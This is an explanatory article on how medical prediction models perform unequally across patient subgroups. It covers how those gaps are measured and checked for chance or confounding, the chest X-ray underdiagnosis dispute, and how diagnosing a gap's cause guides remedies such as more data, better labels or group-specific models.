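# Using performance gaps between patient groups to improve medical AI for the groups it serves worst

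## What does it mean to improve a medical model for the patients it serves worst?

A medical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's records to estimate how likely an event is, such as death, a diagnosis or the failure of a transplanted organ. Developers usually report a model's overall performance across all patients, which can be good even when the model performs poorly for some of them. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic, such as sex, age band, ethnicity or the scanner that took their images. A performance gap is the difference in a stated measure of model quality between two subgroups, or between a subgroup and all patients.

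In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in three models. The first used records from an American intensive care unit to predict, 48 hours after admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The second predicted whether a kidney graft would fail within 360 days of a visit to a German transplant center. The third used ambulance records to sort German emergency patients by urgency. The team trained each model once, then scored it separately on groups such as women, men and older patients.

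In the mortality task, the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.89 overall and 0.86 for Black patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to how rare deaths are, was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. In the graft task, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women. The triage model caught 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but 78% among children and 67% among patients with no recorded age.

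Roller and colleagues argue that a model with known weaknesses can still help where doctors have no other decision support, provided it comes with something like a medicine's package insert, listing its performance by subgroup. They warn that disclosure must not become a substitute for fairness, and that a known gap should prompt developers to improve the model for the disadvantaged group or even build a new one for it. They did neither themselves, so their proposal does not show which kind of improvement works, or when.

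Many developers never identify performance gaps between patient groups. Of the 121 studies in the scoping review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, only eight explicitly reported performance by subgroup or took steps against bias.

### What the measures measure

Developers train a model on a training set of past patients' records. Each record has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, such as whether the patient died. The developers then score the model on a test set of other patients. This is called internal validation if those patients come from the same population as the training set, and external validation if they come from another place, period or setting.

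Ten invented patients, five from each of two groups, are enough to show how the usual scores work.

| Patient | Group | Predicted risk of death | Died? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | A | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | A | 60% | No |
| 4 | A | 45% | No |
| 5 | B | 40% | No |
| 6 | B | 30% | Yes |
| 7 | A | 25% | No |
| 8 | B | 15% | Yes |
| 9 | B | 10% | No |
| 10 | B | 5% | No |

Suppose doctors act on any risk of 30% or more, so the model flags patients 1 to 6. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here it flags three of the four patients who died, so sensitivity is 75%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Three of the six flagged patients died, so precision is 50%. Precision is 50% within each group, but sensitivity is 100% in group A and 50% in group B, where the model misses patient 8.

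The AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The table has 24 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The patient who died has the higher risk in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.71. Random guessing would give 0.5. The model ranks every pair correctly within group A (an AUC of 1.0) and four of the six pairs within group B (0.67).

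The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity as the threshold falls. A common approximation of the area under it is the average of the precision at each point where the model catches one more death. In group B those precisions are 1/2 (at patient 6) and 2/3 (at patient 8), which average 0.58. If every survivor in group B had a twin with the same predicted risk, the model would rank patients equally well and the AUC would stay at 0.67, but the average precision would drop to 0.42, only because deaths would be rarer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the area under the precision-recall curve for depending on how common the outcome is, and recommends the AUC for judging how well a model separates patients.

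Black patients' lower death rate probably explains some of the shortfall in their score of 0.45. In the mortality test set, 9% of Black patients died, against 12% of all patients. The death rate cannot explain everything, since only 8% of Hispanic patients died and their score was 0.77. When Roller and colleagues redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, the model's advantage for White over Black patients on this measure was statistically significant. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the test set held 270 Black patients, of whom 24 died, and the 95% interval around their score runs from 0.23 to 0.63. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that maximizing this measure can favor the groups in which the event is most common, which is a reason not to use it to guide repairs.

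Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. In the table, the model predicted 3.0 deaths in group A, where two patients died, and 1.0 in group B, where two also died. These errors cancel in the total, so the model appears perfectly calibrated overall, with 4.0 predicted deaths and four actual deaths.

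No ranking measure can show whether predicted risks are too high or too low, because dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In 894 women its AUC was 0.91, yet 23% more of them had cancer than it had predicted. When a group's predicted risks are too low, sick patients fall below the threshold at which doctors act. The two scores that Roller and colleagues give for the mortality task cannot show whether this happens to Black patients.

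### Worst served by the model, or by the health system

Hispanic patients had the highest AUC of any subgroup in the mortality task, 0.97. By most measures of access to care, the US health system serves Hispanic Americans worst. CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026) reports that 21.9% of Hispanic adults aged 18 to 64 had no health insurance in 2025, compared with 11.3% of Black, 8.5% of White and 4.9% of Asian adults. The Commonwealth Fund's *2026 State Health Disparities Report* (2026) found that Hispanic adults were the most likely to go without care because of cost in 43 of the 50 states with available data.

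An underserved group, meaning patients who get worse care or access from the health system, is therefore not always the group for which a model performs worst. The two can be the same, as when Black patients had the lowest AUC of the ethnic groups in the mortality task. The Commonwealth Fund finds that Black people are more likely than White, Hispanic or Asian American people to die early from avoidable causes. Hispanic people have trouble getting care but die early less often than Black or White people, perhaps because they are younger on average and smoke less. Which group the health system serves worst therefore depends on whether we measure access or outcomes.

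The comparison is limited because national insurance figures do not describe the patients of one intensive care unit, and the 0.97 was calculated from 106 Hispanic patients, eight of whom died. Roller and colleagues found no significant difference between Hispanic and White patients.

A high AUC in an underserved group may also mean less than it seems. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions months later. Its AUC was 0.93 in Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, and 0.86 in White patients. The Black patients' risks were more spread out, which makes high-risk patients easier to tell from low-risk ones. When the researchers compared them with White patients of similar age, health and pain,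 the gap shrank from about 0.07 to about 0.04 and was no longer significant, though matching also left fewer White patients to test, which makes significance harder to reach. The researchers interpret this to mean that a group can have a high AUC partly because some of its members are in much worse health than others.

One answer is that a model should work best for the groups with the worst health. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe a score developed at Google that is higher when a model performs better for groups with worse existing health outcomes. They tried it on a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. For conditions other than cancer, people over 70 had the worst outcomes, and the model did not perform best for them. But they show that a developer could game the score. Suppose group A has worse health than group B. A model that is right for 75% of group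 A and 70% of group B scores higher than one that is right for 75% of group A and 80% of group B, even though it is ten percentage points less accurate for group B and no more accurate for group A.

### Leveling up and leveling down

That example is a case of leveling down, which narrows a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Leveling up narrows it by improving results for the worse-served group. Either could close the gap among the ten patients in the table, where sensitivity at the 30% threshold was 100% in group A and 50% in group B. If doctors lower the threshold for group B to 15%, they catch patient 8, and sensitivity is 100% in both groups. If they instead raise the threshold for group A to 85%, they miss patient 2, and sensitivity is 50% in both groups. A report that gave only the difference between the groups would show zero in either case.

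Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why software makes the second repair even though nobody would choose it knowingly. Many fairness methods look for the most accurate model whose sensitivity is equal across groups. Changing the predictions the model is least certain about loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. The method therefore flags more borderline patients in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one. Raising the worse-served group's sensitivity all the way to the better-served group's original level would mean overturning predictions the model is more certain about, which would lose more accuracy.

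Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a lung cancer model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in White patients. Flagging more uncertain cases among Black patients leads to some needless scans but fewer missed cancers, a trade most doctors would accept. An optional second step moves some White patients from high risk to low risk so that the two groups' rates of missed cancers match. This finds no more cancers in Black patients. The outcome can be even worse. They cite earlier work on image classifiers by Dominik Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering average sensitivity in every group.

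They object to lowering performance for some patients when doing so helps no one else. Where a hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, giving one patient a place may really mean denying it to another, and the hospital has to weigh that choice openly. In other cases, they propose replacing the demand for equality with a floor, such as a minimum sensitivity that the model must reach in every group. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a more recent work on medical images, takes the same position and notes that leveling down can have fatal consequences for patients. A floor gives developers a target but no method for reaching it, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes leveling down as a problem without a definitive solution.

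Moving a threshold is also a limited kind of leveling up. Lowering it added no false alarms in the table, but that was luck, because with more patients a lower threshold nearly always flags more healthy people. It also leaves group B's AUC at 0.67, since the model still ranks patient 5, who survived, above both patients who died, and improving that ranking requires something the model does not yet have.

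### From a gap to a remedy

How to improve a model for the group it serves worst depends on why the gap exists. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) therefore set out three steps to follow in order. Developers first verify that the gap is real, since faulty labels, an unrepresentative test set or an age difference between the groups can create an apparent one. They then diagnose the cause, which may be the amount of data, its quality, the design of the model or the difficulty of the prediction. They choose a remedy only after they have diagnosed the cause.

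There are four main ones:

- Developers can collect more data from the group, if the training set holds too few of its patients for the model to learn their patterns well.
- They can correct the labels or improve the measurements, if the records misstate who was ill or the inputs reveal less about this group than about others.
- They can retrain the shared model, the one used for all groups, for instance by making it more flexible or by giving the group's errors more weight.
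- They can build a group-specific model, if the same inputs point to different risks in different groups, and accept that it will have fewer patients to learn from.

A remedy that does not fit the cause can waste years. If the inputs carry too little information about a group, even unlimited records of the same kind will not reduce the lowest error the model can reach. But Petersen and colleagues concede that the available methods for diagnosing the cause are not guaranteed to work, so a developer may have to try a remedy on partial evidence and see what happens.

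That is why the fourth step, retesting every group, matters. *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article on clinical prediction research, warns that some modeling strategies meant to reduce inequalities have made them worse. The retest has to give each group's own result before and after the change, because a gap can narrow either when the worst-served group improves or when the other groups get worse. Schaekermann and Horn attach a strict condition to their score that a change may not worsen the result for any group.

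The last step is to monitor the model in use. Patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals and change over time. A difference between the patients a model was trained on and those it is now used on is called a distribution shift, and it can reopen a gap that the retest showed had closed.

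## Is the performance gap real?

A model can score worse in one group of patients than in another even if it works equally well for both. Such a gap can come from chance, the choice of measure, differences in age or illness between the groups, or errors in the test labels.

### Chance

Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.85 across all patients. In one small group, it finds 30 of the 40 patients who have the disease, a sensitivity of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.60 to 0.86. The model's sensitivity for this group may therefore be as high as it is for patients overall, or much lower.

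Only patients with the disease count toward sensitivity, so a large group can still have too few cases to test for a gap. If the true sensitivities in two groups are 0.85 and 0.75, a study needs about 250 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a model predicts death and 9% of patients die, each group needs about 2,800 patients to include 250 deaths. Roller and colleagues had only 24 deaths among the Black patients in their mortality test set.

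For more complicated measures, such as a difference in AUC, developers often use a bootstrap test. A computer builds a new set of the same size as the test set by drawing patients from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw. It then calculates the gap in the new set and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. If the range containing the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the original gap is statistically significant. If patients have several images each, the computer should draw patients rather than images, because two X-rays of one person are not independent evidence.

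Bootstrap redraws reuse the same patients, and a computer can make enough of them for almost any difference to look certain. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. For one gap, between White men and Black women, it reports a P value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work. The test used could not produce so small a value from 666 images, even if the two groups' results did not overlap at all. Yang, Liu and colleagues probably ran it on the bootstrap redraws.

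Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a model works equally well in 15 groups and a developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 54%, assuming the tests are independent. The number of groups grows quickly when developers combine characteristics. For example, two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and three insurance types make 180 combinations.

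The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 15 tests and a level of 0.05, a P value has to fall below 0.0033. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and suits a developer who wants a shortlist to investigate. It sorts the P values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the second with twice that, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results are false alarms.

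Both corrections make real gaps in small groups harder to detect, so the lack of a significant gap does not mean that the model works equally well for every group. The worst result among many small groups also tends to look worse than it is, because it is partly due to chance. Among 48 X-ray findings, the largest age gap that Yang and colleagues report is 100 percentage points, for tubes in the windpipe, based on only 163 images. A developer can check such a gap by testing the model on new patients from the same group.

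### Measures that change with the outcome rate

If a model ranked patients at random, its precision (the share of flagged patients who die) would equal the group's death rate at every threshold. The baseline of the precision-recall curve is therefore 0.09 in a group with 9% mortality and 0.13 in a group with 13%. The difference in precision can be larger for a model that ranks patients better than chance. If it catches 80% of deaths and wrongly flags 10% of survivors in both groups, its precision is 44% in the first group and 54% in the second.

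Even when outcome rates are equal, the best possible model can score differently in two groups. Suppose half the patients in group A have a 10% risk of an illness and the other half have a 90% risk, while group B is split evenly between risks of 40% and 60%. A model that gave every patient exactly the right risk, and flagged those above 50%, would catch 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B. It would be perfectly calibrated in both groups, and no model with the same inputs could do better.

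Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, generalize this point. They analyze six ways in which groups can differ, such as in their inputs, how common the outcome is, or how the inputs relate to the outcome. In each case, even the best possible model may score unequally across groups on at least one measure. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect a population with real health disparities, and recommend that developers also compare patients who are alike.

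### Age, illness and selection

Suppose a model catches 85% of cases in people under 60 and 65% in older people, whatever their ethnicity. If people under 60 make up 80% of the cases in one ethnic group and 20% in another, the model's sensitivity is 81% in the first group and 69% in the second. Age is then a confounder, meaning that it differs between the groups and affects the result. The model still misses a larger share of cases in the second group, but collecting more data from that group without regard to age might not solve the problem.

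To test whether age explains a performance gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole test set so that its ages match those of the group in question. Each patient counts for more if people of that age are more likely to belong to the group. If the group's actual score differs from the reweighted score, age does not explain the gap. Developers can match patients in the same way on all the model's inputs, or on predicted risk. Matching on predicted risk checks whether calibration is the same in each group.

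In a test of the method on US census data, differences in the inputs explained much of the performance gap between ethnic groups when a model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. They generally did not explain the gaps when a model predicted whether someone had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

A gap that disappears after matching may still be avoidable. Suppose a model performs poorly for older patients because it trained on too few of them, and one ethnic group is older than another. Matching on age would remove the gap between the two groups, just as it would if older patients' outcomes were unavoidably harder to predict. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish between these cases.

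Regression is another way to separate the effects of patient characteristics, because it estimates several at once. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans and estimated the effects of sex, age, tumor type, tumor grade, surgery and the source of the scan in 569 patients. For one part of the tumor, the models' overlap with the correct outline was 1.37 standard deviations lower in patients whose tumor was not a glioblastoma, the most common aggressive type. For the whole tumor, overlap was 0.13 standard deviations higher in men than in women, a borderline significant difference. A comparison of men and women that didn't account for tumor type could mostly reflect which tumors they had.

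Adjustment can also hide a gap that unequal care produced. If doctors diagnose women later than men, the women in the test set will be sicker, and matching men and women on severity will hide the resulting gap in performance. A developer therefore needs the results both before and after adjustment.

Selection into the dataset is a different problem, because statistics cannot adjust for missing patients. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, built models that recognize childhood obesity from earlier diagnoses. They began with 49,694 matched pairs of children with and without obesity, but only 4,843 pairs had the weight and height measurements needed at both visits. The models worked better for Black children and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers suggest that the most informative diagnoses were more common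 among these children. The result may not hold for the roughly 90% of pairs they excluded, especially if children who see doctors often are more likely to have complete measurements.

The effect of selection depends on what determines which patients enter the dataset. Pfohl and colleagues show that if entry depends only on the model's inputs, the best possible model for the dataset is also the best for the wider population. If entry depends on both the outcome and the group, a model can look well calibrated for every group in the dataset but be wrong about patients outside it.

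### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

All these problems came up in a dispute about models that read chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large American datasets and on all three combined (707,626 images). They focused on the label "no finding," meaning the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of images with a disease that the model labels "no finding." They used the same threshold for all patients.

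In the dataset from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often even higher for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The opposite error, overdiagnosis, was less common in the same groups. The researchers argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively labeling underserved patients as healthy.

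Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model was trained five times with different random starting points, and the confidence intervals show how much results vary between those runs but not between samples of patients. In one dataset the pattern was reversed, with the most underdiagnosis among men and people over 80. The researchers note that this test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80, and that the hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. The Boston hospital recorded ethnicity and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care, so the results by ethnicity and insurance leave out about 100,000 X-rays.

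In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected that differences in age and disease rates could produce the same pattern. In one of the datasets, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 had the label "no finding," depending on ethnicity, compared with 14% to 21% for younger women. Image models can estimate age and sex from an X-ray, so a model trained on these data may give young women higher "no finding" scores, even when they are ill. With a single threshold for all patients, it would miss more sick young women and wrongly flag fewer healthy ones.

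Their other objection is that the test labels may be biased. The researchers split each dataset at random into training and test sets, so if doctors underdiagnose a group, both sets contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill and doctors recorded 20 of them as having no finding. A fair model that recognizes all 100 as ill would be marked wrong on those 20, while a biased model that copies the doctors would miss them and get a perfect score, so the test cannot show which model is fair. In this example, though, the fair model's apparent errors would count as overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found extra underdiagnosis, so this kind of mislabeling would not explain their result by itself.

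The labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, were also noisy. When radiologists checked part of one dataset, the software's "no finding" labels had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of only 0.76 out of 1. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by Seyyed-Kalantari's team, had called such labels "silver" at best. Petersen and colleagues explain that random errors in test labels make a model look worse than it is. If one group's labels contain more errors, the model will appear to work less well for that group even if it actually works equally well for every group. They cite a finding that errors in standard chest X-ray datasets were most common among the oldest patients.

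Mukherjee, Shen and Liu criticized the study in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). The journal published a reply to both critiques that year. The original article had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases. It had also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because a group whose illnesses the model misses more often is worse off whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues, who did not claim that the models were fair, replied to this kind of argument that the remedy depends on the reason for the gap. Developers can correct for different ages and disease rates with new thresholds or reweighting, but biased labels may require doctors to relabel the images.

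Later studies support parts of both positions. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues resampled test sets from two of the datasets to correct for differences in ethnicity, age and disease rates. The gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) confirmed that a model trained on the Boston data had a higher underdiagnosis rate for Black patients than for White patients at a fixed threshold. It found no significant difference between the two groups in AUC or calibration error, which suggests that much of this gap comes from where the threshold is set rather than from a weaker ability to recognize disease in Black patients.

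Radiologists rather than software labeled the 666 X-rays that Yang and colleagues used, so the objection about software labels doesn't apply. Their model's rate of missed disease varied more across groups than the rates of three other radiologists who read the same images. If the gaps existed only because some groups' X-rays are harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar gaps. But the sample is small, and the model again used one threshold for everyone.

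Studies have repeatedly found higher miss rates for some underserved groups at a single threshold. Differences in age and disease rates explain part of this gap, but no study here shows how much of the rest comes from biased labels. A developer who finds such a gap has good reason to act on the missed diagnoses, but not yet to assume that the model has learned doctors' prejudices.

### Searching for groups nobody listed

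Developers can compare only the groups they have recorded. If the records do not mention pacemakers, for example, a model might fail on patients who have them and nobody would notice. Subgroup discovery methods search for such groups automatically.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, describe one method. A separate model, trained on ordinary photographs and captions, converts each medical image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The algorithm combines these features with the prediction of the model under test and sorts the images into 15 groups. It looks for the groups that make the data most probable, using this product for each image and group:

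P(group) × P(image features | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ

A higher γ gives the prediction more weight in the sorting. Developers form the groups on one set of images, then measure the model's performance for each group on another. They can sort the images without diagnoses or patient details.

The team tested the method by adding two marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, mostly to images of sick patients. A model trained on these images learned to rely on the marks. The method had no information about either mark, but it separated the images into the four possible combinations and revealed gaps in accuracy that a comparison based on only one mark had missed. Marks this obvious are easier to find than most real differences between patients.

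Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied the method to a model that detects an enlarged heart, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They report that accuracy on a test set of 22,281 images ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 in the discovered groups and from 0.80 to 0.94 in groups defined by recorded data such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones differed significantly in accuracy from all other images.

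Much of the wider range in accuracy may come from differences in disease rates. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, and this model correctly identified 94% of normal hearts but only 47% of enlarged ones. The share of images showing an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups, but only from 10% to 24% across the recorded groups. If the model identified normal and enlarged hearts at the same rates in every group, its accuracy would be 0.90 in the group where 8% of images show an enlarged heart and 0.65 in the one where 61% do.

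The worst group also reflects how the algorithm sorts images, which is partly by the model's own predictions. The model gave the images in this group high scores and flagged nearly all of them, but only 61% had the label for an enlarged heart. Any model that produces false positives is likely to have a group like this. Without it, the discovered groups' accuracies range from 0.76 to 0.92, which is hardly wider than the range among the recorded groups.

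In a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of enlarged hearts. A standard comparison would have missed this, because the model found 47% in severely obese patients as a whole, the same as in everyone else. Sorting patients by the model's predictions can exaggerate such differences, and the estimate for this group is uncertain by about ten percentage points, but the gap is large enough to be worth checking in new patients.

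Some groups had no strong link to any recorded characteristic. In one of them, the model found 22% of enlarged hearts. Software can still check whether a new X-ray belongs to such a group and, if it does, warn the doctor that the model often misses disease in similar images or send the image to a specialist. Developers can also track the group's results over time and ask radiologists to look for a feature its images share.

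The researchers noticed pacemakers this way in another group on which the model performed poorly. After they retrained the model to reduce its errors in that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the 200 images with known pacemaker labels. With so few images, the improvement could be due to chance.

If the group has no name, a hospital cannot recruit more of its members, because nobody can identify them before they have an X-ray. The developer also cannot say whether the gap is unfair to a particular community or what caused it. A different method may also fail to find the same group. When Bissoto and colleagues used a model trained on medical data to describe the images, they found groups linked to lung disease and old age, but no longer found a link with body mass index.

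Developers still need to compare patients by sex, age and ethnicity. Only one of the 15 original groups was significantly linked to an ethnic group, Pacific Islanders. If a model performed slightly worse for Black patients on every kind of image, those patients would be spread across all 15 groups and the search could miss the gap.

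## Why does the model do worse for one group?

After confirming that a performance gap is real, a developer needs to find its cause. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into estimator bias, variance and irreducible error. A better-suited model reduces estimator bias, training data from more patients reduces variance, and better measurements reduce irreducible error. A developer who knows which part differs between two groups therefore has a good idea of what to change.

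### The three parts of a model's error

If the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a new random sample of the same number of patients, the predicted risks for any one patient would differ slightly from model to model. The mean prediction is the average of those risks. The best prediction is the patient's true risk given the inputs, which is the share of people with exactly those inputs who have the outcome.

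- Estimator bias is the difference between the mean prediction and the best prediction. It is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice.
- Variance is how widely the models' predictions scatter around their mean. It is usually high when the training set is small.
- Irreducible error is what remains even with the best prediction, because patients with the same inputs can have different outcomes.

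If the outcome is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, the three parts add up to the expected squared error:

average of (prediction − outcome)² = average of (mean prediction − best prediction)² + average of (prediction − mean prediction)² + average of (best prediction − outcome)²

Suppose 30% of patients with a certain set of inputs die, and models trained on three different samples predict risks of 10%, 20% and 30% for them. The mean prediction is 20%, so the squared bias is 0.1², or 0.010. The variance is 0.007. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.210. The total error is 0.227, and more than 90% of it would remain even if every model predicted the correct risk of 30%.

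Irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of inputs. If a new blood test could split these patients into halves with risks of 5% and 55%, their irreducible error would fall from 0.210 to about 0.148.

Chen and colleagues prove similar formulas for a model's rates of error, missed cases and false alarms. In these formulas, variance can lower the error, because when most of the models are wrong about a patient, the ones that disagree with them are right.

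The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in their irreducible error, estimator bias and variance. The best possible model has no estimator bias and no variance, so its gap equals the difference in irreducible error. If irreducible error differs between the groups, a model can have the same expected error in both only with new measurements of the patients or added error. Suppose the lowest achievable errors are 0.10 in group A and 0.16 in group B. A model with the same inputs can make the groups equal only at 0.16 or above, which means raising group A's error.

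Two groups can also have equal errors by accident if one has more irreducible error and the other has more bias or variance. A developer who saw no gap would then miss a chance to improve the model for the second group.

Variance is the easiest part to measure. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, each on a different random resample of the same dataset. All 100 models agreed about one person but split evenly about another, so the second person's prediction depended on which model was used. A medical developer can do the same and check whether the models disagree more often about patients in one group. Even when the models agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

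The other two parts, estimator bias and irreducible error, are harder to measure because nobody knows patients' true risks. But irreducible error does not depend on the model, so it cancels out when a developer compares two models on the same patients. If a more flexible model has lower error for a group, and a change in variance does not explain the improvement, the original model had more estimator bias than the flexible one.

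### What a learning curve can show

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training patients. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve to each group:

error = a n^(−b) + d

Here n is the number of training patients from the group, a sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and b sets how quickly that error shrinks as n grows. The floor, d, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. It consists of irreducible error and any remaining estimator bias.

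Suppose the error in group A is 2n^(−0.5) + 0.10 and in group B it is 0.8n^(−0.5) + 0.16.

| Training patients from each group | Error in group A | Error in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.16 |

With 100 patients from each group, group A would seem to need help. With 400 from each, there is no gap. With 1,600 from each, the model is better for both groups than it was with 400, but it does worse for group B than for group A. A developer cannot tell from a single test which group would gain more from new patients, because that depends on the slope of each curve. Here, going from 400 to 1,600 patients per group gains 0.05 for group A and 0.02 for group B. To get group B below 0.16, the developer needs different inputs or, if the floor comes partly from estimator bias, a different model.

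The floor is hard to estimate from small samples because the error is still falling. Group A's curve, which would level off at an error of 0.10 with unlimited data, passes through 0.30, 0.241 and 0.20 at 100, 200 and 400 patients. The curve 1.15n^(−0.292), which has no floor and keeps falling toward zero, passes through 0.30, 0.245 and 0.20. Even with 1,000 test patients, an error rate of 0.24 is uncertain by nearly 0.03 in either direction, so the developer could not tell these curves apart.

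Real learning curves can also have other shapes. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) plotted curves for many kinds of model on 265 spreadsheet-style datasets. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the usual pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns, and in some, error rose as the training set grew. The share of irregular curves was 3% for random forests, which combine many decision trees, 5% for logistic regression and 28% for a simple neural network. Standard formulas fit the irregular curves less well.

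Learning curves are still useful for predicting the effect of a modest increase in data, which depends less on the floor. Newer tools such as AEquity use them to guide data collection.

### Predicting deaths from intensive-care notes

Chen and colleagues tried their approach on the notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They used notes from the first 48 hours to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Their model, a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words, had an AUC of 0.81.

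The model's error differed significantly between five ethnic groups. It was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the total, and highest for patients recorded as "Other," who made up about 15%. White patients made up 71% but did not have the lowest error, so group size cannot fully explain the differences.

To see where the gaps were largest, the researchers used software that sorts notes into 50 topics according to which words occur together. For the topic containing words such as "metastatic" and "tumor," the error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30:

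| Ethnic group | Error rate among cancer patients |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 12.3% |
| White | 18.5% |
| Asian | 21.6% |
| Black | 25.4% |
| Other | 30.2% |

They then trained the model on larger and larger samples and estimated that more notes would not reduce the error for cancer patients. They recommended collecting different information instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed medical history. Their theory suggests this remedy for irreducible error.

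They did not test that remedy, and the cancer figures have weaknesses. The dataset included only 832 Hispanic patients across all conditions, so the estimate for those with cancer is based on few people. Death rates also affect error rates, so differences in death rates may explain part of the range. Across the whole dataset, 18.4% of patients recorded as "Other" died, compared with 10.3% of Hispanic patients. Black patients had almost the same death rate as Hispanic patients, 10.9%, but about twice the error rate among those with cancer. Death rates can less easily explain that difference, unless the two groups' cancer patients died at very different rates.

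### Matching causes to remedies

Petersen and colleagues turned this theory into a guide for medical developers. It covers five causes and gives ways to check for each, along with possible remedies.

| Cause | What it increases | How to check | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same inputs mean different risks in different groups | Estimator bias | Train a model on the group alone, or balance the groups | Build a group-specific model, or add inputs that explain the difference |
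| The model is too inflexible | Estimator bias | Try a more flexible model, or balance the groups | Use a more flexible model |
| A flexible model has too few patients from the group | Variance | Plot a learning curve for each group | Collect more patients, or use a simpler model |
| The outcome is harder to predict in the group | Irreducible error | Plot a learning curve for each group | Add or replace measurements, or predict something else |
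| The labels are wrong or biased | Estimator bias, and errors in the test itself | Ask experts to relabel some records, or compare the labels with other outcomes | Correct the labels, or predict a different outcome |

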